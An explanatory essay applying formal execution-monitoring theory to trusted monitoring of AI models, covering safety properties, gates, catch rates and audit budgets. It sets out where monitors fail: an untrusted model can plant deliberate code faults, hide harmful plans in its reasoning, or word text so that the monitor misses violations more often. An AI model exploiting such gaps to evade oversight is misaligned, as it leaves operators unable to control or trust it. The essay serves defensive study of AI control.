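# Trusted monitoring of AI systems as a form of execution monitoring

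## What are an execution monitor and a trusted monitor?

An execution monitor is a mechanism that watches a running system one action at a time and steps in before the system breaks a rule. Firewalls work this way, and so does the part of an operating system that checks each request to open a file. Trusted monitoring is a form of execution monitoring in which a weaker AI model that the operators trust screens the actions of a stronger one that they don't. Computer scientists have studied execution monitors for half a century and have exact results about what they can and cannot do. Trusted monitoring is recent, and most evidence of how well it works comes from tests.

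### Targets, traces and policies

The idea of a monitor arose in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might write a program to seize control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, proposed a "reference monitor", a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The last requirement alone ruled out treating an ordinary operating system of the day as the monitor, since the one Anderson examined had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

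Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) defined execution monitoring mathematically, and its vocabulary is still standard. The *target* is the system whose actions the monitor watches. In trusted monitoring, the target is the untrusted AI model, whose actions include sending messages and running commands. A *trace* is the sequence of actions the target takes, which may be finite or infinite because some systems run with no planned end. A *policy* is a rule that defines acceptable behaviour. The *execution monitor* receives each action just before the target takes it and intervenes if adding that action to the trace so far would violate the policy. In Schneider's basic version, the monitor can intervene only by terminating the target.

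In one of his examples, the policy forbids the target from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two internal states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and starts in the first. The first file-reading action moves it to "file read", where it stays. In that state, it allows every action except sending a message. It has no permitted transition for that action, so it halts the target if the target tries to send one. The monitor doesn't need any information about the file's contents or the message's purpose.

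The monitor works only from the steps it has seen. It has no access to the target's future actions or to other runs the target might have made. Schneider excludes compilers from his class because a compiler that analyses a program's code before the program starts does have that sort of information. He also assumes that the monitor can stop the target, that the target cannot alter the monitor, and that the monitor's record of the target's actions is correct and complete. In the file-reading example, "send" has to cover every way the target could send a message, including any the designers forgot.

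### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with the traffic lights at a crossing. The safety property is that the north–south and east–west lights are never green at the same time, and the liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green. The safety property is violated as soon as both lights are green at once, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. But a driver stuck at a red light can never be certain that the liveness property has failed, because the light might still change.

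Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned this intuition into definitions. Take a policy to be a set P of acceptable infinite traces.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has at least one continuation that lies in P.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable moment, and no later behaviour can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour. Many requirements mix the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, the requirement that a program finish with the right answer combines "it never finishes with a wrong answer" (safety) and "it finishes" (liveness).

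Schneider proved that an execution monitor can enforce only safety properties, where "safety" is a technical term that differs from the everyday word. A small change in wording can determine whether a requirement is a safety property. "The light turns green eventually" is a liveness property, while "the light turns green within three minutes" is a safety property, because once the light has stayed red for three minutes, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Schneider also gives the example of a seller who has taken payment. A rule that the seller may do nothing except deliver the service is a safety property, and a seller who simply stops working complies with it. A guarantee that payment leads to service is a stronger requirement and is not a safety property.

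### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint on monitors for AI agents, works with an example that is simple enough to carry a long argument. An AI assistant can send email and transfer money on behalf of its user, and it must keep to three rules:

1. **Personal data.** The assistant never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
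2. **Transfer cap.** Its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a fixed amount in a day.
3. **Revocation.** Once the user has revoked its access, it sends nothing further.

Each of these is a safety property, because each violation happens at a particular action and no later action can repair it. Suppose the daily cap is $1,000 and the assistant proposes three transfers to the same person, of $400, $500 and $200. The first two bring the total to $900 and may go ahead. The third would bring it to $1,100, so the monitor has to stop it before the money leaves. The $200 transfer would be allowed on its own, but it violates the cap because of the earlier transfers in the trace.

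To enforce the cap, the monitor needs a running total for each recipient and a clock that the assistant cannot tamper with. The revocation rule needs only one bit of memory. For the personal-data rule, checking the recipient against the approved list is also mechanical, but deciding whether the body of an email contains personal data requires interpreting it. A phone number, for example, may belong to a private person or to a shop. Ray therefore treats the cap and the revocation rule as rules a program can check exactly, and the presence of personal data as something only a fallible judge can assess.

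A perfect monitor would meet two standards, soundness and transparency. A monitor has *soundness* if the trace that leaves it, meaning the actions that take effect, never violates the policy. It has *transparency* if it leaves every trace that already complies unchanged. Either standard is trivial to meet alone, since a monitor that blocks every email and every transfer is sound, and one that blocks nothing is transparent. Ray calls a monitor effective only if it meets both standards for every sequence of actions that the assistant might propose, so a monitor that could miss even one email that violates the policy is not sound.

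### A model as the monitor

Trusted monitoring uses an AI model as the monitor. Ray describes AI control, the line of research that includes trusted monitoring, as "a trusted monitor with a threshold and budget over an untrusted model". The untrusted model proposes an action, such as an email with a given text and recipient. The trusted model reads the proposal, usually together with some of what came before, and returns a score for how suspicious it looks. Actions that score below a threshold set in advance by the operators go ahead, and the monitor flags the rest. Depending on the scheme, the monitor may block a flagged action, replace it with another, defer it to a trusted model or a person, or queue it for audit.

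Operators call a model "trusted" if they believe that it will not work against them. The term does not imply that the model has good judgement. A trusted model is usually weaker than the target, because if it were as capable, operators could give it the work directly. This puts the scheme at a disadvantage, since the monitor will often understand less than the model it checks.

Some monitors also use scores and graded responses without distinguishing between trusted and untrusted models. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that inspects an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. It combines fixed rules with a score and two calibrated thresholds to determine whether to let the plan run, refuse it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. The monitor improved on rules alone by 27.3 percentage points in choosing the right response. Hossain and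 colleagues attribute this gain to a single step, in which the score determines whether the monitor refuses a plan with exactly one critical violation or asks the user to confirm it.

A monitor that works by scores makes errors of two sorts. Its *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that it lets through, and its *catch rate* is one minus the miss rate. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant actions that it flags. If θ stands for the threshold, Ray's definitions come to this:

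- miss rate = P(score < θ, given that the action violates the policy)
- false-alarm rate = P(score ≥ θ, given that the action complies)

Lowering θ reduces the share of violations the monitor misses but increases the share of compliant actions it flags. With perfect checking, both rates would be zero.

Suppose a monitor misses 20% of violations and flags 1% of compliant actions. These figures are invented, so that different arguments can use the same numbers. The monitor screens 10,000 of the assistant's emails, ten of which would send personal data to an unapproved recipient. On average, it flags eight of those ten and about 100 of the 9,990 compliant emails. Most of the flagged emails are compliant because compliant emails are so much more common than violations.

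Someone must then review the roughly 108 flagged emails. The *audit budget* is the number or share of actions that a reliable but expensive reviewer can examine. With a budget of 50 emails, the reviewer would leave more than half of the flagged ones unread, and the operators would need a rule for handling the rest.

### Proof and measurement

Before anyone relied on a monitor, Anderson wanted it certified, which required a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the finished system matched the design. He was sceptical of the usual alternative, which was to test the system by hiring a "tiger team" to break in. A successful break-in shows that the system has a flaw, but Anderson argued that a failed attempt leaves its security unknown, because the result depends so heavily on who was on the team.

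Proofs of this sort now exist for working monitors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for Copilot, a framework that generates monitoring code for safety-critical systems. Each time Copilot compiles a monitor, the tool produces a proof that the compiled program gives the same outputs as its specification when given the same inputs. The proof does not show that the specification itself is right.

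*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a guarantee for AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses within limits set by an operator. Every trace that the monitor lets through stays within those limits, even if an outsider has hijacked the underlying model or the model is deliberately working against its operator. Lean 4, a proof-checking program, has verified the core theorems. The guarantee requires that the monitor can observe every relevant effect before it happens and block it. It doesn't cover the content of messages, for which the paper offers only best-effort checks. A similar theorem could cover the assistant's transfer cap and its revocation rule, but it could cover the personal-data rule only if something else had already correctly labelled which emails contain personal data.

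Supplying such labels is the sort of work people now give to language models. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tether* that many production systems already use a second language model to review an agent's commands before they run, but that such a reviewer is probabilistic and cannot provide a formal guarantee. A trusted monitor has the same limitation. Its operators measure its catch rate on a set of test cases, which does not prove that it will judge the next case correctly.

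Researchers developed enforcement theory for monitors they could prove correct. The operators of the illustrative monitor have a measured catch rate of 80% instead of a proof. How much of the theory still applies to their monitor?

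## Which policies can an execution monitor enforce?

### Three conditions

Schneider proved that an execution monitor can enforce only safety properties, because of three limits on what such a monitor can do. Schneider defines a policy very broadly, as any condition on the whole set of traces that a target can produce. These traces vary with the target's inputs and with chance.

Write T for the set of traces that a target can produce, and 𝒫(T) for "this target satisfies the policy". The monitor applies some test to the trace in front of it, and ok(σ) means that the trace σ passes. The first i steps of σ are σ[..i], and τσ is the finite trace τ followed by σ. If a monitor can enforce the policy, three conditions hold:

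1. **Separate judgement.** 𝒫(T) is true exactly when ok(σ) is true for every σ in T. The monitor sees only one run, so each trace must pass or fail by itself.
2. **No recovery.** If ok(τ) is false for a finite trace τ, then ok(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. A trace that has failed stays failed.
3. **Finite detection.** If ok(σ) is false, then ok(σ[..i]) is false for some finite i. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

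Many sensible rules break the no-recovery condition. Suppose a rule required the email assistant to follow every transfer with a receipt. Just after a transfer, the trace doesn't comply, but sending the receipt would fix that. The assistant might stop before sending it, and the monitor has no information about what the assistant will do next, so the monitor could guarantee the rule only by refusing the transfer. This would be stricter than the rule, because the monitor would also refuse transfers that the assistant was about to follow with a receipt.

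The theorem now follows in two steps. If a trace violates the policy, then by finite detection some finite beginning of it fails the test. By the no-recovery condition, every continuation of that beginning fails too. Every violation is therefore detectable and irreparable at some finite point in the trace, which is the definition of a safety property.

Schneider concludes that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces any looser one, because removing traces from a target never breaks a safety property. The monitor may, however, stop traces that the looser policy allows. He also concludes that if several monitors run side by side and any of them can stop the target, together they enforce all their policies. The assistant's operators can therefore give the transfer cap and the revocation rule to two small programs and leave only the personal-data rule to a model, so that the model's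 mistakes can't weaken the cap.

### A security automaton

Schneider's *security automaton* turns a safety property into a machine that can check it. It has four parts:

- a countable set Q of states
- a set Q₀ of initial states, taken from Q
- a set I of input symbols, which here are the target's actions
- a transition function δ, which gives the states the automaton may move to from each state on each action

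The automaton keeps a set of current states, which starts as Q₀. When it reads an action a, it replaces that set with all the states that δ allows from any current state on a. If the new set is empty, it rejects the trace. It has no accepting states and accepts any trace it never rejects, so it can also handle traces that never end.

For the rule against sending a message after reading a file, the automaton has three transitions:

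- from "no file read" to itself, on any action except FileRead
- from "no file read" to "file read", on FileRead
- from "file read" to itself, on any action except Send

The table runs the automaton on two traces that differ only in their last action.

| Step | Compliant trace | Current states | Violating trace | Current states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | {no file read} | | {no file read} |
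| 1 | Send | {no file read} | Send | {no file read} |
| 2 | FileRead | {file read} | FileRead | {file read} |
| 3 | Compute | {file read} | Compute | {file read} |
| 4 | FileRead | {file read} | Send | empty, so reject |

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the target. It allows the Send at step 1 because the target has not yet read a file. The Send at step 4 leaves the automaton with no current states, so the monitor terminates the target before the Send takes effect.

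Larger policies need too many states to draw. Schneider writes them as variables with guarded commands, each of which pairs a condition with an update. The assistant's transfer cap needs only one command for transfers, where k is the recipient, v the amount and spent[k] the total so far that day:

transfer(k, v) and spent[k] + v ≤ 1000 → spent[k] := spent[k] + v

If the condition is false, no command applies to the transfer and the automaton rejects it.

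### Comparing runs and waiting forever

An information-flow policy restricts what an observer can learn about one thing by watching another. Such a policy fails the separate-judgement condition. Suppose the policy is that nobody can learn the value of x by looking at y. The set of all possible traces satisfies this policy, because every value of x occurs with every value of y. The subset of traces in which y equals x violates it, because y reveals x. A test on single traces cannot express the policy, because if every trace in the full set passes, every trace in the subset passes too.

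*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to AI agents. In its example, a scheduling assistant may tell other people when its user is free, but its messages must not depend on why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday. The assistant offers Tuesday if a busy slot on Monday is a confidential job interview, and Thursday if it is an ordinary meeting. Both offers are true and permitted, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy. Showing this leak requires comparing the traces of the two runs.

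Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. Each run complies when taken alone, so flagging it would be a false alarm. This holds however capable the monitor is, because the result doesn't depend on how it reaches its decision. In their experiment, nine language models almost always approved the steps of a violating example when shown one action at a time, but flagged the violation when shown both runs together. A search program constructed the example, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't estimate how often agents leak information this way.

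A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking every message once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar. This rule is a safety property, but it would also block many harmless messages.

An execution monitor also cannot enforce unbounded availability, such as a guarantee that no user waits forever for a printer, but the reason is different. This is a liveness property. Any finite execution could still continue in a way that satisfies the policy, so it fails the finite-detection condition. A guarantee that no user waits longer than a fixed number of seconds would be a safety property.

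### Safety properties beyond a monitor's reach

Schneider proved that every policy an execution monitor can enforce is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce every safety property. His counterexample is a maximum wait measured in seconds. A monitor can terminate the target, but time keeps passing, so the violation happens anyway. If the policy counts the target's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a terminated target takes no more steps.

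Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory. They divide actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Two of their policies show what difference this makes:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops.

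The login rule and the delivery rule are both safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule. It can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can refuse the next login. Under the delivery rule, a trace with a request and three ticks still complies, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. It also can't block the fourth tick, which breaks the rule.

Basin and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition of safety. Every violating trace must have a finite beginning whose every continuation violates the policy, and that beginning must not end in an action the monitor can only observe. The assistant's revocation rule meets this definition. The monitor can't prevent the user from revoking access, but it can block every email the assistant tries to send afterwards. A rule that the assistant answer urgent messages within an hour would not meet it. *Runtime Enforcement With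 Partial Control* (2015) refines the division, since some monitors can block an action but not add it to the trace, and others can add it but not block it.

The monitor's own response can also break a policy. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a rule that a program must perform a certain action, such as writing a log entry, before it terminates. This rule is a safety property. But if a program is about to terminate without writing the entry, a monitor that can only terminate programs can't prevent the violation, because terminating the program would also break the rule.

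### Four assumptions about the implementation

Schneider's automaton enforces its policy only if the real system meets four assumptions. Schneider had conventional programs in mind, and a language model that reads the target's output meets some of the assumptions better than others.

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, but a real monitor has finite memory. Some safety properties need unlimited memory. Schneider's example is the requirement that a variable always equal the sum of all its earlier values, since that sum can grow without limit. He expected practical policies to need only modest storage, as the assistant's rules do.

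A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so operators must cut or summarise a long trace. How much this matters depends on the policy. Hamlen and colleagues discuss work by Fong (2004) on monitors that record which actions have occurred but not their order or number. Such a monitor could enforce the rule against sending after reading a file. It couldn't enforce the transfer cap, because it would record two transfers of $400 to the same person as one. A model working from a summary can lose the same kind of detail, so a program should keep the running total. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the runtime monitors it reviews guarantee safety only for the next step or a short horizon.

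**Control over the target.** The monitor must be able to stop the target from acting. A model that returns a score can't do this alone, so the software around it has to hold each proposed action until the score arrives. If the software lets actions run first, the scheme can only record violations. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which analyses AI safeguards as execution monitors, states more generally that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls. The software can hold back an email from the assistant, but it can't stop the recipient from forwarding one already sent. Whether a scheme meets this assumption depends on how the operators have built it, and hardly at all on which model they use as the monitor.

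**Complete and correct input.** Every relevant action must reach the monitor, and the monitor's record must match what the target does. A trusted model often reads a proposed action as text, such as a shell command, and the command's effect can depend on files that the text doesn't show. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent may not upload a copy of a particular data file unless it has since rewritten the copy. If the agent uses separate tools for copying and writing files, they can state this rule directly in their policy language. If it uses a general command line, the monitor receives each action as a string of text, and their policy only approximates the rule. A language model may interpret such strings better than a fixed pattern does, but it still has to infer the command's effect, so it meets this assumption only where the tools already report what each action does.

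**Isolation.** The target must not be able to change the monitor's state or its transitions. Operators can partly meet this assumption by keeping an untrusted model away from the trusted model's code and weights. But the untrusted model also writes much of the text that the trusted model reads, and the trusted model's score may depend on anything in that text. Ray found that a small change to the text, with the underlying item unchanged, raised the miss rate of eight out of eleven models by 20 to 60 percentage points. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that formal policies which distinguish more finely between cases also depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. Still, the designers of an automaton can list every way an input affects it, because it responds only through transitions they wrote, while the operators of a language model have no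 such list.

### What an algorithm can detect

Schneider's three conditions do not require the monitor's test to be computable. Viswanathan (2000) added the requirement that an algorithm be able to determine, for every finite trace τ, whether ok(τ) is true.

Hamlen and colleagues show why the theory needs Viswanathan's requirement that the monitor's test be computable. In their model, the monitor can read the target's program code, as a monitor inside an operating system could. One possible policy is that the program must eventually halt. A hypothetical test for this policy determines from the code whether the program will always halt, and rejects every trace of a program that might not. This test satisfies all three of Schneider's conditions, because it rejects a bad program at the first step and never reverses that decision. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for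 every program, whether it will halt, so Viswanathan's requirement rules the test out.

With the requirement added, the conditions describe a class of policies that computability theorists call *co-recursively enumerable*. For each policy in the class, there is a procedure that examines a program and stops if it violates the policy, but runs forever if it complies. The procedure checks the program's possible finite traces one at a time and stops at the first bad one. It can therefore confirm a violation, but it may never confirm that a program is safe. A monitor doesn't need that confirmation, because it can wait until the program is about to do something forbidden.

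This gives monitors an advantage over *static analysis*, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Static analysis has to reach an answer in finite time for every program, so it can enforce only policies that an algorithm can decide. For example, it can enforce "the program stops within 100 steps" by simulating 100 steps on every relevant input. It can't enforce "the program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer", because deciding this for every program would solve the halting problem. A monitor can enforce that policy by checking each write. It can also enforce any policy that static analysis can, provided it has the same information, by running the analysis at the program's first step. The practical advantages of static analysis are that it doesn't slow the program down and that it finds problems before the program starts.

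*Program rewriting* changes the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues require the new program always to comply with the policy and, if the original already complied, to be equivalent to it. In their example, a directory contains a secret file, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this policy, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour in two different situations, and no algorithm can do that for every program. A rewriter can enforce it by altering the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file, without having to work out whether the original program would have violated the policy.

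Operators could solve the scheduling assistant's problem in a similar way. If they give the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy slots, its messages can't depend on why a slot is busy, because it never receives that information. A monitor reading the messages one run at a time could not ensure this without false alarms.

Hamlen and colleagues also found that the co-recursively enumerable class is broader than the set of policies monitors can enforce. It includes the rule about logging before termination, which a monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce. It also includes policies whose violations a monitor detects too late. Suppose a policy forbids programs from using a resource after announcing that they have finished with it. After a program makes this announcement, a service gives the resource to another program and can't take it back. The monitor can detect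 a forbidden use but can't stop it, so two programs may already be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the announcement by any program that might use the resource later, and identifying those programs would again require solving the halting problem.

Hamlen and colleagues correct the definition by requiring that the combined behaviour of the program and monitor satisfy the policy. On their account, monitors can enforce the policies that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by a program rewriter.

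| Mechanism | When it acts | Policies it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Before the run | Those that an algorithm can decide for every program | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Execution monitoring | During the run | Those whose violations an algorithm can detect while there is still time to prevent them | The program never writes to the start-up part of the disk |
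| Program rewriting | Before the run, by changing the program | Those that the monitor can enforce, and some others | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that model checking, which examines all the states a system can reach, handles richer policies than runtime monitors, but the number of states explodes at realistic scales. This limits its practical use for AI agents.

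Even when a policy is precisely defined, it can be hard to tell whether a monitor can enforce it. Basin and colleagues show that if a finite-state machine can describe a policy, an algorithm can determine whether the policy is enforceable, although this may take a great deal of computation. No such algorithm exists for the wider class of context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

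### Gates for irreversible actions

Schneider's monitor terminates the target, which would be a drastic response to one bad email. Ray studies a *gate*, which allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. If the gate blocks an action, the assistant carries on, and the policy applies only to the actions that take effect. Ray assumes that these actions are irreversible, as a sent email or a completed transfer usually is.

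The gate may consult a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an email contains personal data, and Ray's first theorem assumes that the answers are always correct. Call a finite trace a *good prefix* if at least one continuation of it complies with the policy. For a policy that permits at least one trace, Ray's result is that a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if:

- the policy is a safety property, and
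- an algorithm with access to those facts can determine whether any finite trace is a good prefix.

The theorem covers deterministic gates built as register automata, which are closely related to Schneider's automata with storage for data and counters. For these gates, an automaton of the same kind must be able to recognise the good prefixes. Ray extends the result to any gate that a computer can run, which is the form given here.

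One direction of the proof constructs the gate. Before each action, the gate checks whether adding it to the actions that have already taken effect would still give a good prefix. If so, the gate allows the action. Otherwise, it blocks it. The gate is sound because its output is always a good prefix, and a trace violates a safety property only if some finite beginning of it is not a good prefix. The gate is transparent because every finite beginning of a compliant trace is a good prefix, so it never blocks an action in a compliant trace.

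The other direction starts with a sound and transparent gate and supposes that its policy is not a safety property. Then some violating trace x = x₁, x₂, x₃, … has no beginning beyond repair, so for every n there is a compliant trace that starts with the same n actions. Propose the actions of x to the gate in order:

1. Some compliant trace starts with x₁. The gate is transparent, so it must allow x₁ there. It has received exactly the same input in the case of x, so it allows x₁ there too.
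2. Some compliant trace starts with x₁, x₂. By the same reasoning, the gate allows x₂ after x₁.
3. The argument repeats at every step, so the gate allows the whole of x.

But x violates the policy, which contradicts the gate's soundness, so the policy must be a safety property. Running the gate on a finite trace and checking whether it changes anything also gives an algorithm for recognising good prefixes. The gate leaves every good prefix alone because it is transparent, and it intervenes in every other finite trace because it is sound.

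The contradiction depends on how soundness is defined. Ray's formal definition requires only that every finite beginning of the trace can still be repaired, which is true of x. Under that definition, a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing every liveness property. The proof works if soundness requires the complete trace to comply, even when it is infinite.

Ray shows that a gate can't enforce any further policies by replacing actions, and that a gate that makes random choices can still enforce only safety properties if it must be sound and transparent with probability one. Edit automata, a more powerful kind of monitor, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, but to do so they must be able to hold actions back and release them later.

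The theorem assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data or whether an action is harmful, but in trusted monitoring the model's answers can be wrong. Suppose the operators replace the correct answer about personal data with the illustrative model's score, and block every email that scores θ or more. If the model always gives the same score to the same input, the gate perfectly enforces the policy "send no email that scores θ or more". This policy is a safety property that an algorithm can check. But it differs from the personal-data rule, because the model still misses some emails that contain personal data and flags some that don't.

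## Can a monitor enforce a ban on harmful actions?

A program can check the transfer cap and the revocation rule because both are precise. The operators of an untrusted model usually want something broader, namely that the model does nothing harmful. Whether a monitor can enforce this depends on what "harmful" means, and there are at least three readings:

- **Listed actions.** The model never takes an action on a list that the operators have written.
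- **Harmful effects.** The model never takes an action that causes harm, whether or not anyone listed it.
- **Harmful intent.** The model never takes an action in order to cause harm.

A monitor can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions. It can enforce a ban on harmful effects in some cases, but it can't enforce a ban on harmful intent.

### Listed actions

Let B be the set of forbidden actions. A trace complies if none of its actions is in B. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it as long as a program can determine whether any given action is in B.

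The alignment contracts of David and colleagues are an elaborate version of such a list. In their main example, a security firm uses an AI agent to test a client's website. The agent may send only two types of web request, GET and HEAD, and only to subdomains of example.com. It may send at most 10,000 requests, may not touch local files or start programs, and may report only to the operator's dashboard. Before each action, the monitor checks five conditions:

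1. The target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this type of action.
3. The contract doesn't separately forbid it.
4. The running totals stay within budget.
5. Any disclosure that the action declares goes to an approved recipient.

If the monitor stores the running totals, the work for each check doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

In one run, the agent requests a page on the client's site and receives a redirect to an address outside it. The monitor allows the original request but blocks the one that would follow the redirect. It also blocks an attempt to break in through a login form, but only because the attempt uses a POST request, which the contract doesn't allow. If the contract allowed POST requests to that address, the attempt would pass all five checks, because none of them examines the content of a request.

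Writing the list also takes judgement. For example, a subdomain of the client's site may point to a server that another company runs, and the operators must decide whether the agent may test it. David and colleagues make these decisions before the run and turn the pattern of names into a fixed set of network addresses.

The guarantee covers only the actions on the list, and some harmful actions won't be on it. For example, a $900 transfer to a fraudster complies with the assistant's $1,000 transfer cap.

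### Harmful effects and hidden faults

Suppose an untrusted model writes software for a company, and the policy is that it never submits code with a hidden fault, meaning that some input would make the code delete the company's customer records. This policy has the form of a safety property, because once the model submits a faulty program, it has violated the policy whatever happens afterward. But to check a submission, the monitor must determine from the code whether any input would trigger the deletion.

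Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof for the deletion fault is short. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would delete the records on some input. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program that does the following:

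1. It ignores its own input.
2. It runs M on x in a simulation that has no outside effects.
3. If the simulation finishes, it deletes the customer records.

The new program is faulty exactly when M halts on x. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. David and colleagues use the same construction to show that operators can't always certify in advance that a tool their agent has acquired will never attempt a forbidden action.

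The ban on submitting faulty code is therefore a safety property, but no algorithm can recognise its good prefixes. It fails Ray's test for a gate that is both sound and transparent, so any gate on submissions must let some faulty programs through or block some faultless ones.

The theorem does not rule out checking a particular program, and programmers can prove many individual programs correct. If every program had to stop within a fixed number of steps and take inputs of a fixed size, a checker could in principle try every input, but in practice there are far too many. Suppose a payroll program calculates pay correctly for everyone except the holder of one ten-digit account number. There are ten billion such numbers, so a tester who tries a thousand at random has a one in ten million chance of finding the fault. A person or a model reading the code might notice the special case immediately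 if the code shows it clearly.

Some harmful effects depend on facts that appear in neither the code nor the trace. For example, whether a transfer to a new supplier is harmful may depend on whether the supplier is fraudulent, and no computation on the assistant's past actions can settle that. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a monitor can fail. It may lack the computing power to work out the answer from what it observes, in which case a different mechanism might succeed. If it cannot observe something the policy depends on, every mechanism with the same observations fails.

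### When the violation happens

The operators could instead define the violation as the deletion itself. The policy would then be that no program may delete customer records, and the violation would happen when the code runs. A monitor can enforce this policy by checking each command, as it can enforce the ban on writing to the start-up part of a disk.

This solution has two requirements. First, the monitor must still be in place when the code runs. David and colleagues therefore require operators to confine acquired tools to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which every relevant action reaches the monitor. The company has no such control over software that customers run on their own machines, so the last step at which its monitor can intervene is when the company accepts the code.

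Second, the monitor must recognise the harmful step when it comes. A command that deletes a record is easy to recognise, but the payroll program's wrong payment looks like any other payment, so a monitor would need a separate calculation of the correct amount to compare it with.

Testing code for longer doesn't solve this problem. A search through a program's possible runs can confirm a fault but may never confirm that there is none, and the monitor has to accept or reject the code at some point. If it accepts, the program may do damage before the search finds a fault.

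Operators therefore do better to count the harmful effect as the violation wherever their monitor can still detect and block it. Where it can't, they have to judge the code when deciding whether to accept it, and no test can do that correctly for every program.

### Harmful intent

Suppose two models submit identical payroll programs containing a fault. One model introduced the fault by accident and the other did so deliberately. If their earlier actions were also the same, a monitor receives identical input in both cases and has no basis for treating them differently. If the policy forbids only deliberate faults, allowing both programs lets a violation through, and blocking both stops a permitted action.

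David and colleagues state the condition formally. Here obs(τ) is what the monitor can observe of a trace τ. A set of acceptable traces is observable if any two traces with obs(τ₁) = obs(τ₂) are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. A ban on harmful intent fails this condition because a harmless model and an adversarial one can produce the same observations.

It is also doubtful whether such a ban is a policy in Schneider's sense. His policies depend only on the set of traces a target can produce. If the two models would act identically on every input, they have the same set of traces, so none of his policies can permit one and forbid the other. More plausibly, the model that planned the fault would act differently on some other input. Their sets of traces would then differ, but a monitor that sees only one run still couldn't tell them apart, just as it can't detect an information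 leak that shows only when two runs are compared.

Adding the model's written reasoning to the trace could help the monitor. A stated plan to cause harm is strong evidence of the model's intent. But the model writes this reasoning itself, and a model that hides a harmful plan may write the same reasoning as a model that has no such plan.

Some facts close to intent, such as who asked for an action, can be recorded in the trace, but they help only if the model judging the action can use them. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases in which an AI agent proposes the same action in response to the same instruction. The instruction comes from the user in one case and from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give instructions, in the other. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance. When Ray also gave the judges the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion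 parameters rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in about 97% of the pairs. The figure was 56% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion.

The agent's intent often doesn't matter for preventing damage, and David and colleagues' guarantee holds regardless of it. Intent matters more when operators decide whether to keep using the model, because a model that planned one fault has probably planned others.

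### Stricter rules

When no program can check the policy that operators want, they can enforce a stricter policy that a program can check. One example is the rule that stops the scheduling assistant from sending messages once it has read why its user is busy. The usefulness of a stricter policy depends on how many acceptable actions it blocks.

To exclude the deletion fault, a company could accept only code that contains no delete commands and can't create any when it runs. Or it could require each program to come with a proof that it never deletes customer records. Finding such a proof may be hard, but a program can check it. Both rules reject some fault-free programs. Every checkable rule that excludes all faulty code must reject some, because a rule that accepted exactly the fault-free programs would be the test that Rice's theorem rules out.

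For the same reason, there is no best stricter rule. Any checkable rule that accepts only fault-free programs rejects at least one fault-free program. The company can add that program to the rule as a named exception, which gives a looser rule that is still checkable and excludes every faulty program. It can repeat this forever without reaching the policy it wanted.

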